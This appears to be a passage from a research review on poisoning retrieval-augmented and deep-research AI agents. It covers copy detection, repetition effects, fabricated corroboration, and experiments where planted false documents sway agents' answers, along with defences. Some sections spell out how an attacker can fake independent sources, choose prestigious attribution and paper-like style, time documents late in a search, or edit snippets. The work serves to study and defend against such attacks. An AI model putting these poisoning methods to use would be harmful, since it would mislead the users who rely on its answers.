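| All independent | 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
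| Two share an origin | 4 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three share an origin | 3 | 10% | 2.8% |
| Four share an origin | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| All share an origin | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Counting by origin helps most when copies make up a majority but several other origins remain. When three of five sources are copies of one another, it cuts the risk from 10% to 2.8%, the same as for three independent sources. It cannot cut the risk to 0.86%, the figure for five independent sources, because there are only three origins.

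Irwan Rahadi's position paper *Counting copies as evidence* (August 2026) proposes a measure for this, which Liu and colleagues describe as an "effective independent evidence count". Survey statisticians have long used a similar measure for samples in which some people count more than others. They square the total weight and divide it by the sum of the squared weights. For three origins with three, one and one records, that gives 25 ÷ (9 + 1 + 1), or about 2.3 independent records. The result is below three because one origin supplied most of the records.

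Copies still help protect against tampering after publication. If someone alters one newspaper's reprint of an agency story, the other reprints still contain what the agency wrote, and a majority vote can recover it. Suppose the story has a 5% chance of being false when the agency sends it out, and each reprint has a separate 5% chance of being altered afterwards. A single reprint is then wrong about 9.8% of the time, and a majority of five reprints about 5.1% of the time. Adding more reprints cannot bring the risk below 5%, because if the agency's story is false, they all start from the same false story.

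### How shared errors reveal copying

Database researchers ran into this problem long before language models, when they merged listings from websites that copied each other without attribution. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) worked out how to detect the copying from the listings alone. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), which compares such methods, describes theirs as the first Bayesian model for finding true values to account for copying.

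Their example has five sites that list where five database researchers work. Site 1 lists all five correctly. Sites 4 and 5 copy from site 3, and site 5 adds a mistake.

| Researcher | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
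| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong answer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Without sites 4 and 5, the vote is correct for DeWitt and Halevy, two to one, and tied three ways for Carey. Breaking the tie in favour of site 1, which now has the best record on the other researchers, gives the correct answer for Carey too.

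Agreement alone doesn't give the copiers away, because two careful sites will often agree simply by being right. Shared mistakes are much better evidence. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two sites that work separately will rarely make the same mistake. Let ε be the chance that a site's own entry is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of entries that a copier copies. Two sites then give the same wrong answer with probability

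ε² / n if they are independent

cε + (1 − c)ε² / n if one copies the other

Dong and colleagues used ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8 in their main test on real data. With those values, the probability that two sites share a mistake on an entry is 0.04% if they are independent and 16% if one copies the other, which is 400 times as high. A shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely under copying. If the initial probability of copying is 20%, one shared mistake raises it to 99%, and one shared correct answer raises it to 23%. The two sites are five times as likely to differ on an entry if they are independent.

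A shared mistake is evidence of copying even when both sources are unreliable. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) describes two sites that are wrong about US state capitals 80% of the time. They are about 49 times as likely to share a given false capital if one copies the other than if they are independent.

Recognising a shared mistake requires knowing the truth, but finding the truth requires knowing which sites copied. Dong and colleagues deal with this circularity by repetition. Their program starts with rough estimates, works out which sites probably copy, discounts the copied votes, and recounts, repeating these steps until the results settle. A site that copies 80% of its entries from one other site keeps a fifth of a vote, to allow for the entries it gathered itself. In the news-agency example, the agency's claim would get 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 votes, so two independent records that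 agreed with each other would beat it with 2.

The main test used 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops. The task was to find each book's authors, and the researchers checked the results for 100 books against their covers. A plain vote got 71% right. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also weighting shops by their estimated accuracy raised it to 87%. Being copied often was not a sign of quality, since a plain vote among only the ten most-copied shops got 58% right.

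In a simulation where 80% of the sites were copiers, methods that weighted sources by reputation without checking for copies were less accurate than a plain vote. Copiers have matching entries, so they look accurate and get extra weight, which reinforces their mistakes.

### Fake sources that disguise their copying

Dong and colleagues also tested their method against deliberate falsification. They took 25 simulated sites, of which only five were independent, and added fake sites that all gave the same false value for a chosen item. If the fake sites were also identical on everything else, even 1,000 of them couldn't change one answer.

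The defence was much weaker against fakes that varied. When they copied each other on only half of the other items, six were enough to falsify the target item. Four were enough when they copied 80% of the other items from a site that was accurate on everything except the target. Falsifying five items at once took more than 700 of these accurate fakes, because each additional shared lie gave the method more evidence of copying. The defence is therefore weakest against someone who wants to change a single answer, which is the aim of many attacks on AI systems.

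*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for common mistakes also stops working when a site copies from a reliable one, because there are few mistakes to share. The undetected copying does no harm until someone poisons the reliable site, and then each copy counts as another vote for the false claim. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests a way to detect partial copiers: if a site's accuracy on the entries it shares with another site differs greatly from its accuracy on the rest, it probably copied the shared ones.

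All of this is harder to apply in an AI assistant than in a bookshop database. The bookshops listed many of the same books, so they had many chances to repeat each other's mistakes. An assistant that retrieves five passages for one question gets only one claim from each source. The operator of a large search service could compare the same sites across millions of questions, but the model reading the prompt doesn't have that history.

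### What repetition does to a model's answer

A language model could in principle discount records that repeat each other. Liu and colleagues tested this with real evidence on disputed yes-or-no questions. The prompt started with two records on one side and one on the other. They then either repeated the single record until it appeared four times or added three different records on its side.

In four small open models, the copies raised the share of answers on that side by 9 to 49 percentage points, and the different records raised it by 10 to 61 points. Copying one record produced 69% to 96% of the shift that four different records produced, depending on the model and question set. Two models with about 14 billion parameters were no more resistant, and copies shifted their answers by 31 to 52 points. Labelling the copies and telling the model to count each source once clearly helped in only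 three of eight combinations of model and question set.

The way a system divides text into records can also exaggerate or suppress evidence, even when no text is copied. Splitting one source's words into several records usually increases their influence, and merging several sources into one record usually reduces it. In a test closer to a marketing campaign, Liu and colleagues took one brief with three facts about an invented product and restated it as four short records in different genres. Presenting them as four records instead of one raised support by an average of 10 to 27 points in three models and lowered it by 4 points in the fourth. The effect varied widely with the order of the records. In one model, the same change lowered support by 14 points with the records in one order and raised it by 33 in the reverse order.

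Rewording the copies does not seem to weaken the effect of repetition either. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one side or the other. On 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted the model's initial answer. The documents were either all different or all paraphrases of one.

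| Model | Changed its answer with different documents | Changed its answer with paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in every model. Different documents had more effect when there were only one or two, but paraphrases had more as the number of documents grew. Style could explain part of the gap. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents were paragraphs from the web, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour text written by language models. The safer conclusion, which is still worrying, is that paraphrases worked at least about as well as independent documents.

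When the prompt already contained one document on each side, models changed their answers less often, and each further paraphrase had less influence than the last. In Llama 3.1 70B, different documents now had more influence than paraphrases, but smaller models did not show this consistently. An accurate record that explicitly contradicts the poisoned one may therefore help even when outnumbered.

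Ross and colleagues found that copies and paraphrases made almost no difference to accuracy. That finding is compatible with these results because their documents never disagreed and the models had no prior answer to override. They describe repetition as a tiebreaker in conflicts, and an attacker always creates a conflict if any honest record answers the question.

### Credibility against repetition

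A model that can't count independent origins might still give more weight to the more reliable source. Schuster and colleagues tested this in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented both the facts and the sources, such as newspapers, so neither could have appeared in the models' training data. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same invented person, product or organisation but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how the model's probabilities changed when they attributed the tables to different sources, and ran every pair in both orders.

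The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over both named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation, accounts with more followers, and information with a named source over information without one.

The researchers then set one government table against social media in three ways. When two different users each posted the same table, all 13 models now favoured the social media claim, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. When a single table named both users in its heading, so that the claim had two sources but appeared only once, the shift was 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government's claim. When one user posted the same table twice, the shift was 30.0 points, although no second user had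 confirmed the claim.

When models seem to follow a majority, they are mostly responding to repeated text. Showing the same user's claim twice had almost as much effect as adding a second user with their own table. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preference for the government source.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. The training data covered only 12 invented entities and used newspapers and individuals as sources. The test used other entities and the two source types left out of training, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When the model chose between a government table and a repeated table with no source, the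 effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, or 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

This result is encouraging, but the trained model learned to ignore repeated tables rather than to recognise independent sources. After training, it also gave less weight to two different users who posted identical tables. Schuster and colleagues tested exact copies in a multiple-choice format, and an attacker would probably reword them. A credible source name also offers little protection if the system takes it from the page, because the attacker can write whatever name works best.

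### Why text alone cannot always reveal an origin

An operator could try to group records by origin before the model sees them, but the text alone won't always show where a record came from. Suppose two local websites report that a river rose 3.2 metres overnight. Each may have read its own gauge, or one may have copied the figure from the other, and the text of both pages could be the same either way. A program that reads only the pages must then give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

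Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed rule can recover the origins correctly in every case if and only if no two possible histories produce the same text with different origins. A more capable model can't overcome this limit, because the missing information is not in the text and would have to come from elsewhere, such as a record of provenance. The proof rules out only a guarantee, so a program can still guess well on most pages.

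How well a system guesses which sources share an origin depends on the method. In the marketing-campaign test, programs that looked for exact copies or overlapping phrases failed to link the reworded records in any of 96 sets. A program that compared meanings, using the same kind of encoder as a retriever, grouped all 96 correctly. It also kept the records apart in all 96 sets with separate origins. But those records came from a laboratory, a user panel, an endurance test and service data, and they reported different facts. On the open web, independent witnesses to the same event often say nearly the same thing, and a program that compares meanings could mistake their accounts for copies.

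In the five-source example, failing to notice that three records share an origin leaves the risk at 10% when it could be 2.8%. Wrongly treating three independent sources as one, and keeping only one, raises the risk from 0.86% to 2.8%. Missing real copies is the worse error at these odds, which is an argument for grouping sources fairly aggressively. That argument is weaker on topics with few honest sources, where discarding two of them might leave only the poisoned one.

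### Fabricated corroboration

If a system gives more weight to independent confirmation, an attacker has a reason to fake it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested how agents respond to this. They asked ten AI agents for product recommendations in a simulated web of 72,039 real pages, to which they added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The number of poisoned pages, the brands and the underlying false claims stayed the same throughout. Only the presentation changed, over three levels:

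- Direct assertion: posts on personal or community pages simply make the claim.
- Contextual camouflage: the claim sits inside an ordinary-looking guide, ranking or review.
- Apparent corroboration: official-looking pages support the claim with invented ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback.

The researchers counted an agent as fooled if it had seen the invented brand on a poisoned page and its final answer presented the brand positively, even if only as worth considering. The fooled rate is the share of exposed runs in which this happened. They ran 120 questions at each level, with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned about manipulation. The table shows averages across the ten agents.

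| Presentation | Fooled, ordinary prompt | Fooled, warning prompt | Checked independently, warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assertion | 43% | 29% | 17% |
| Contextual camouflage | 48% | 36% | 17% |
| Apparent corroboration | 51% | 39% | 17% |

On average, fabricated corroboration made the agents moderately easier to deceive. With the ordinary prompt, it fooled eight of the ten agents more often than direct assertion did. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest increase, from 30% to 52%. The other two, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, were fooled slightly less often. The percentages suggest only about 60 exposed runs per agent at each level, so differences of a few points for a single agent mean little.

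The agents' ability to explain what was wrong with the evidence declined much more steeply. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it recognised evidence that was unverifiable or only seemed independent. With the ordinary prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 for direct assertion to 0.33 for apparent corroboration. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap".

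The last column of the table suggests that less checking was not the reason. With the warning prompt, agents sought and opened new evidence from outside the attack in 17% of exposed runs at every level, but they were fooled more often when the poisoned pages seemed to confirm each other.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of false corroboration, because the most elaborate pages also looked more official and gave more detail. Either difference could persuade an agent without any appearance of independent support. A cleaner test would keep the style of the pages constant and vary only how many separate parties seemed to support the claim.

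## Whether one false source prevails when true sources are present

Whether five sources are safer than one depends on how often a model adopts a false claim when true records are also available. If each source has a 10% chance of being poisoned, the break-even rule requires this adoption rate to be below 24%. Three experiments from 2026 measure the rate more directly than PoisonedRAG did, because they mix one or a few false documents with a larger number of true ones.

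### One false article in an invented internet

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, used GPT-5 to create four miniature internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The people, laws and organisations in them are invented, so a model can't answer questions about them from memory. As a further check, the researchers asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped any it got right at least twice, which left 587 questions.

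Each AI agent could search repeatedly, for up to 100 rounds. A search returned ten titles with snippets, and the agent chose which articles to open. The prompt included a warning that some sources were unreliable and a recommendation to compare them. Every model answered each question ten times with ordinary results and ten times with one false article added at the top of its first search results, while all the true articles stayed available.

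One question is about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles on different sites give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and says the lower figure came from an early draft. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

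| Model | Released | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, false article on top | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The agents hardly reacted when sources conflicted. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high even though their accuracy fell sharply. Long searches didn't reliably help. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline of regulations and still got the order wrong.

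People did far better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the four worlds, they got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. But they answered each question under both conditions, with other questions in between, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The figures are still good enough to show that the questions are answerable, which is all Shah and Ozgur use them for.

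The test was hard for the models even before the researchers added the false article. About 43% of the websites had low credibility by design, the worlds already contained some misinformation, and the questions were meant to require several articles. Shah and Ozgur report how often the models were right, which is not quite the same as how often they repeated the planted claim. Some of the drop in correct answers may have come from other mistakes or failures to answer.

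### One misleading document in a deep-research agent's results

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer investigations on real topics. The researchers took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and made up a false conclusion for each. A language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, in the style of scientific papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. The researchers put these documents into the agents' search results without publishing anything online.

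They tested two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Reports counted as adopting the false conclusion only if they endorsed it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports, and its scores matched those of human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

| Misleading documents available | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
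|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

One document caused most of the damage, and the nature of the false conclusions may help explain why. In one task, the user asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when nobody knows which way its molecules point. The false conclusion is that a well-known chemistry program has a new feature that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it. No such feature exists, so there is no reason for accurate pages on the subject to mention it. Even if those pages greatly outnumber the false document, none contradicts it. Authoritative sources directly contradicted some of the other false conclusions, so the agents could have found evidence against those.

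In most of the remaining tests, the researchers made as many as three misleading documents available. They also measured how often at least one reached the agent, so exposure to the documents can be separated from adoption of their claims.

| System and model | Exposure | Adoption rate when exposed | Adoption across all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51% | 50% |
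| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 81% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 62% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 68% | 65% |

A more capable model was not necessarily harder to mislead. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores highest of the three models on a general index of ability, but Qwen3.5-397B adopted the false conclusion least often in both systems. Intern-S1-Pro looks fairly safe in WebThinker only because the documents reached it less often.

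### Authority, style and timing

An attacker can choose a false document's stated source and writing style, and both clearly affected adoption. Average adoption was 61.0% when the document was attributed to a prestigious institution, 57.7% for a middling one and 46.2% for an obscure one. Style mattered more, with adoption in 61.0% of reports when documents were written like scientific papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts.

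The position of the documents in a list of ten search results made almost no difference to adoption, which was 66.2% when they came first, 64.5% when they came last, and 65.5% when they were spread out by relevance.

Timing had the largest effect. The false conclusion was adopted in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the agent's first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared in its last search, just before it wrote the report. The researchers inserted the documents directly into the results in both cases, so the retriever can't explain the gap. More plausibly, later research sometimes displaces an early falsehood, whereas the agent does no further checking after its last search. WebThinker, which condenses its evidence and drafts the report section by section, adopted early falsehoods about half as often as DeerFlow (27.7% against 53.3%), but adopted late ones slightly more often.

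Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, found a similar timing effect when they gave search agents true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3, and the effect was stronger when the documents appeared later. An attacker can't normally choose which search returns their page, so the 85.5% figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

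Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one misleading document, 54% with three, and 50% to 56% with four or five. It was much less likely than the open systems to adopt a false conclusion from an obscure institution, with adoption at 8% for obscure sources and 54% for prestigious ones. The researchers couldn't alter the product's web results, so they supplied the documents as local files while it also searched the web. It may treat a file from the user differently from a page it finds itself.

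### Asking the agent to verify, and checking the report afterwards

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first added an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources confirmed it. The second gave the finished report to another agent, which searched for evidence on each important claim and corrected or removed any that failed this check.

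Without a defence, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The instruction reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and the later check to between 20% and 58%. Using both worked best for two of the models, with adoption as low as 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, using both was worse than using either alone, with 62% adoption compared with 57% for the instruction and 58% for the check. The checking agent used the same contaminated search results as the first agent, so it could find the misleading documents again and take them as confirmation.

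The models seem able to spot these falsehoods when asked only to check for them. Before the experiment, five models with web search, including the three used in the experiment, each checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five identified as misleading. The three models therefore adopted claims that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them one at a time. They might not catch every false document, since the selection removed the ones they missed.

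### Adding a clean or a poisoned database

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied simpler RAG systems that search once and answer. They tested all 432 combinations of two question collections, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements, four ways of splitting documents and two models. The questions were 100 matched pairs from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The models were Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b, both open models from 2025.

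The comparison most relevant to adding sources had the system search one poisoned database, a poisoned and a clean one, or two poisoned ones. The researchers used a regression to estimate the average effect of changing each setting while holding the others constant.

| Change | Effect on attack success | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add a clean second database | −4.4 points | +6.0 points |
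| Then poison the second database too | +6.2 points | −6.6 points |
| Use gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 points | −8.8 points |
| Use a graph-based retriever instead of keyword search | −14.3 points | +6.5 points |

Adding up the first two rows shows that attack success was 1.8 points higher in a system with two poisoned databases than in one whose only database was poisoned. A second database helped only while it stayed clean, and even then the choice of model made a much larger difference. Gpt-oss-120b was less likely to leave a question unanswered, and it followed the planted text more often.

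The clean database was a copy of the same question collection. It added no sources or facts that the first database lacked, so it mainly gave the genuine passages a second chance to appear. On average, it pushed the best-placed planted passage 1.7 places down the ranking. The benefit may therefore come from repetition, which can help true claims as well as false ones. A database with different content could help more if it covered questions that the first one didn't, or less if it contained nothing relevant to the question the attacker had chosen.

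Retrieving three passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by 4.2 percentage points, and retrieving five raised it by 9.2. The average effect on attack success was smaller. Retrieval depth was not among the five strongest influences, so its effect was at most 4.4 points in either direction. The effect also depended on the retriever. With keyword search, which is easy to manipulate by repeating the words of the question, retrieving more passages often made the attack more successful.

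Splitting documents into chunks of 512 or 768 tokens made little difference, probably because chunks of either size can hold a whole planted paragraph.

### Does search rank matter?

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too heavily on the top search result, while Zhu and colleagues found that rank hardly mattered. The two results are compatible because Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position. They showed that a false article in first place can do great harm, but not whether the same article would have done less in fifth place. They suggest testing other positions.

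The agents also used search results differently. In the invented internets, they saw only titles and snippets and had to choose which articles to open, so placing the false article first could well determine whether an agent read it at all. Zhu and colleagues moved documents within a list of ten but never off it. Neither experiment tested moving an article from a results page the agent never sees to one it does, which is the change that matters most to someone trying to manipulate a search engine.

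The order of documents within the prompt can also matter. Naphade found that models were less likely to abandon their initial answer when a document supporting it came before the opposing ones. Prompt order is distinct from search rank, but the two match when a system pastes results in ranked order.

### Do more false documents make the attack stronger?

The findings on adding more misleading documents are harder to reconcile. In DeerFlow and WebThinker, extra documents added at most about 6 points to the effect of the first. In Gemini Deep Research, three documents had twice the effect of one. In the tests of repetition with directly conflicting records, copies often moved answers by tens of points.

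The effect of repeating a false claim may depend partly on whether a true record contradicts it. If one does, repeating the claim can change which of the two the answer follows. If none does, as with the invented software feature, the first false document already provides the most direct answer available, so further documents change little. This can't explain the result with Gemini Deep Research, which received the same false conclusions as the open systems. Perhaps it is less likely to accept a surprising claim from a single file than from several files that agree, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

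### Results with newer models

GPT-5, the newest model that Shah and Ozgur tested, is now 16 months old, and GPT-4o is more than two and a half years old. Models have since become much better at research tasks, so they may also be better at resisting false sources.

*DRNOISE* (2026) suggests that being good at a task offers little protection against a false source. It has 100 tasks in which no single true record states the answer. In one, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of directories, certificates and delivery records lead to the right supplier. The researchers then added one false document, a short trade review that names a different supplier outright.

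| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task when the false document was present, compared with 7.1 when it was absent. It found at least one true record in every run, but it collected a complete set of records in only 16 of 100 tasks, compared with 45 without the false document. Once it found an answer in the false document, it often stopped looking for the evidence that would have refuted that answer.

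Further tests on GPT-5.4 show how much the rate of switching to the false answer depended on the effort needed to find the truth. The percentages below come from a single run, in which the model originally switched on 84.0% of the tasks it had solved.

| Form of the true evidence | Answers switched to the false one |
|---|---|
| Scattered over many records | 84.0% |
| One set of records replaced by a report that states the true answer | 35.8% |
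| All the records placed directly in the prompt | 8.0% |

The last figure is a share of all 100 tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved every one of them when it had the full records and no false document. So the model could weigh the evidence correctly in most cases, and it failed mainly when it had to gather that evidence itself while an easy answer was already available. This may also partly explain the collapse in the invented internets, where many questions required several articles.

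A general instruction to verify the answer reduced switching from 84.0% to 69.1%. More specific instructions, which told the model not to trust summaries that state an answer and to check the underlying records, reduced it to about 20%. But those instructions describe this particular attack, and an operator wouldn't usually know what form the next one will take. Presenting the claim as an anonymous forum post reduced switching to 54.3%, while presenting it as an official audit report instead of a trade review made no real difference.

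Bi and colleagues tested some even newer models, using invented brands in product searches. The ranges below cover the three ways they presented the claims, from a bare claim to one with fabricated corroboration.

| Model | Fooled, ordinary prompt | Fooled, warning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32–38% | 11–24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30–52% | 17–33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33–48% | 33–49% |

These rates are lower than those in the other experiments, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Each brand had five false pages on average, and an agent choosing a fitness tracker has many genuine products to recommend instead. A more informative result is that the warning helped Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but barely helped GPT-5.6-sol.

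Step-by-step reasoning also helped in the two models where the researchers could switch it on and off. With the ordinary prompt, it reduced the fooled rate from 47.8% to 38.1% in Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% in Qwen3.8-27B. Both protections have drawbacks. Across the ten models in the study, the warning increased the amount of text processed by about a quarter, and the answers became slightly less useful.

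### Applying the break-even test

If five sources each have a 10% chance of being poisoned, the risk of a poisoned answer is 41% times the adoption rate, compared with 10% for a single source.

| Experiment | Adoption rate | Risk with five sources |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur, four models | about 65–86% | 27–35% |
| Zhu and colleagues, one document, open systems | at least 55% | at least 22% |
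| Zhu and colleagues, one document, Gemini Deep Research | 27% | 11% |
| *DRNOISE*, four strong models | 73–98% | 30–40% |
| *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4, true answer stated directly | 36% | 15% |
| *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4, all records in the prompt | 8% | 3% |
| Bi and colleagues, Kimi K3, warning prompt | 11–24% | 4–10% |
| Bi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, warning prompt | 17–33% | 7–14% |

Most of the rates are well above the break-even rate of 24%, which favours the view that adding sources adds risk. But there were exceptions. When GPT-5.4 was given all the evidence, five sources would have been about three times as safe as one. A true majority vote would be much safer still, cutting the risk to 0.86%.

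These comparisons rest on several assumptions. The rates for Shah and Ozgur are probably somewhat too high, because they count every lost answer as an adopted falsehood. The false documents were written for the specific question, and all the calculations assume that real poisoned sources would be as well prepared. A source poisoned clumsily or for another question would do less harm. None of the experiments used exactly five sources. With ten sources, the break-even rate is only 15%, so a system using ten independent sources has to resist false claims better than one using five.

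The rule also assumes that a system with a single source always repeats that source's claim. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested something close to this on Claude Opus 5. Bronder asked the model for an item's colour code and allowed it to decline to answer. The prompt contained one false record and nothing that contradicted it. When the instructions announced the records in advance, the model gave the false code in 117 of 120 trials. When the record arrived unannounced, as the result of an earlier lookup, the model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. Labelling the record as unchecked didn't reduce the number of false answers.

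If a lone false source prevails only 7 times in 24, the single-source system's risk falls from 10% to 2.9%, and the break-even adoption rate for five sources falls from 24% to 7%. Dropping the assumption that a lone false source always prevails therefore strengthens the case against adding sources, at least for models that sometimes decline to answer.

In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool for looking up the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. But the tool was always right, and an agent that checks a claim by searching the web again may get a wrong answer.

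## Whether more searching or more agents protect the answer

Outvoting a poisoned source takes several independent clean ones. Searching many times, or having several agents answer the question and compare results, may find them, but every extra search is also another chance to retrieve the poisoned page. If each search independently has a 10% chance of returning that page, an agent that runs thirty searches has a 96% chance of retrieving it at least once. The extra searches can make up for this only if they also bring in clean pages that the agent hasn't already read.

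### How often different searches return the same pages

Zhang and colleagues measured this overlap on their 176 questions, which fall into 11 topics such as cancelling a cable subscription, choosing a dating app and finding a good brunch. The questions within a topic are rewordings of one another, some with a different city or product. They chose topics where people rely on advice from other users and where someone could benefit from manipulation, so the results don't describe questions in general.

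They looked for pages on eight platforms where ordinary users supply the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. These pages made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses that the three open systems retrieved, and more than half of these pages were on Reddit. A page counted as recurring if it came up for at least two questions in the same topic. STORM retrieved 163 recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one recurring page. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

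The overlap varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 recurring pages for questions about cancelling Comcast's cable service and only one for questions about weight-loss supplements, where official health sites probably dominate the results. Using a second system didn't remove the overlap, since STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of 181 recurring pages. But both used the same Google-based search service, so an agent with a different search engine might share fewer.

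For commercial products, the researchers could see only the pages that the final reports cited. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. Of these pages, 102 recurred, including a video about cancelling Comcast that was cited for 19 questions. Only 3 of the 748 citations from OpenAI's product were to user-generated pages. A research agent therefore seems able to write reports that cite few such pages, although OpenAI's may have read some without citing them.

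### The effect of 13 added words

In the main attack, the researchers added about 13 words to the search snippet of one recurring page per topic. They simulated the change without altering the live web. The change had no effect unless the search returned that page.

| System | Pages retrieved per question | Runs in which the search returned the altered snippet | Cited the page, when returned | Named the invented product, when returned | Named it, all reports |
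|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |

The paper describes its main result, a range of 38–51%, in two ways. In the abstract, this is the share of reports that cited the added text. In the introduction, it is the share that mentioned the invented product, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered snippet. The detailed results match the introduction. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product and 34–61% cited the altered page. Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's version in their survey. A citation is weaker evidence of harm than a mention, because a report may have cited the page for the original content that remained on it.

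STORM retrieved almost five times as many pages as OmniThink, yet it named the invented product more often. It was more likely to encounter the altered snippet, and the other pages didn't make it less likely to repeat the claim. The three systems differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pages. For example, OmniThink's stricter selection of text may have protected it more than retrieving fewer pages did.

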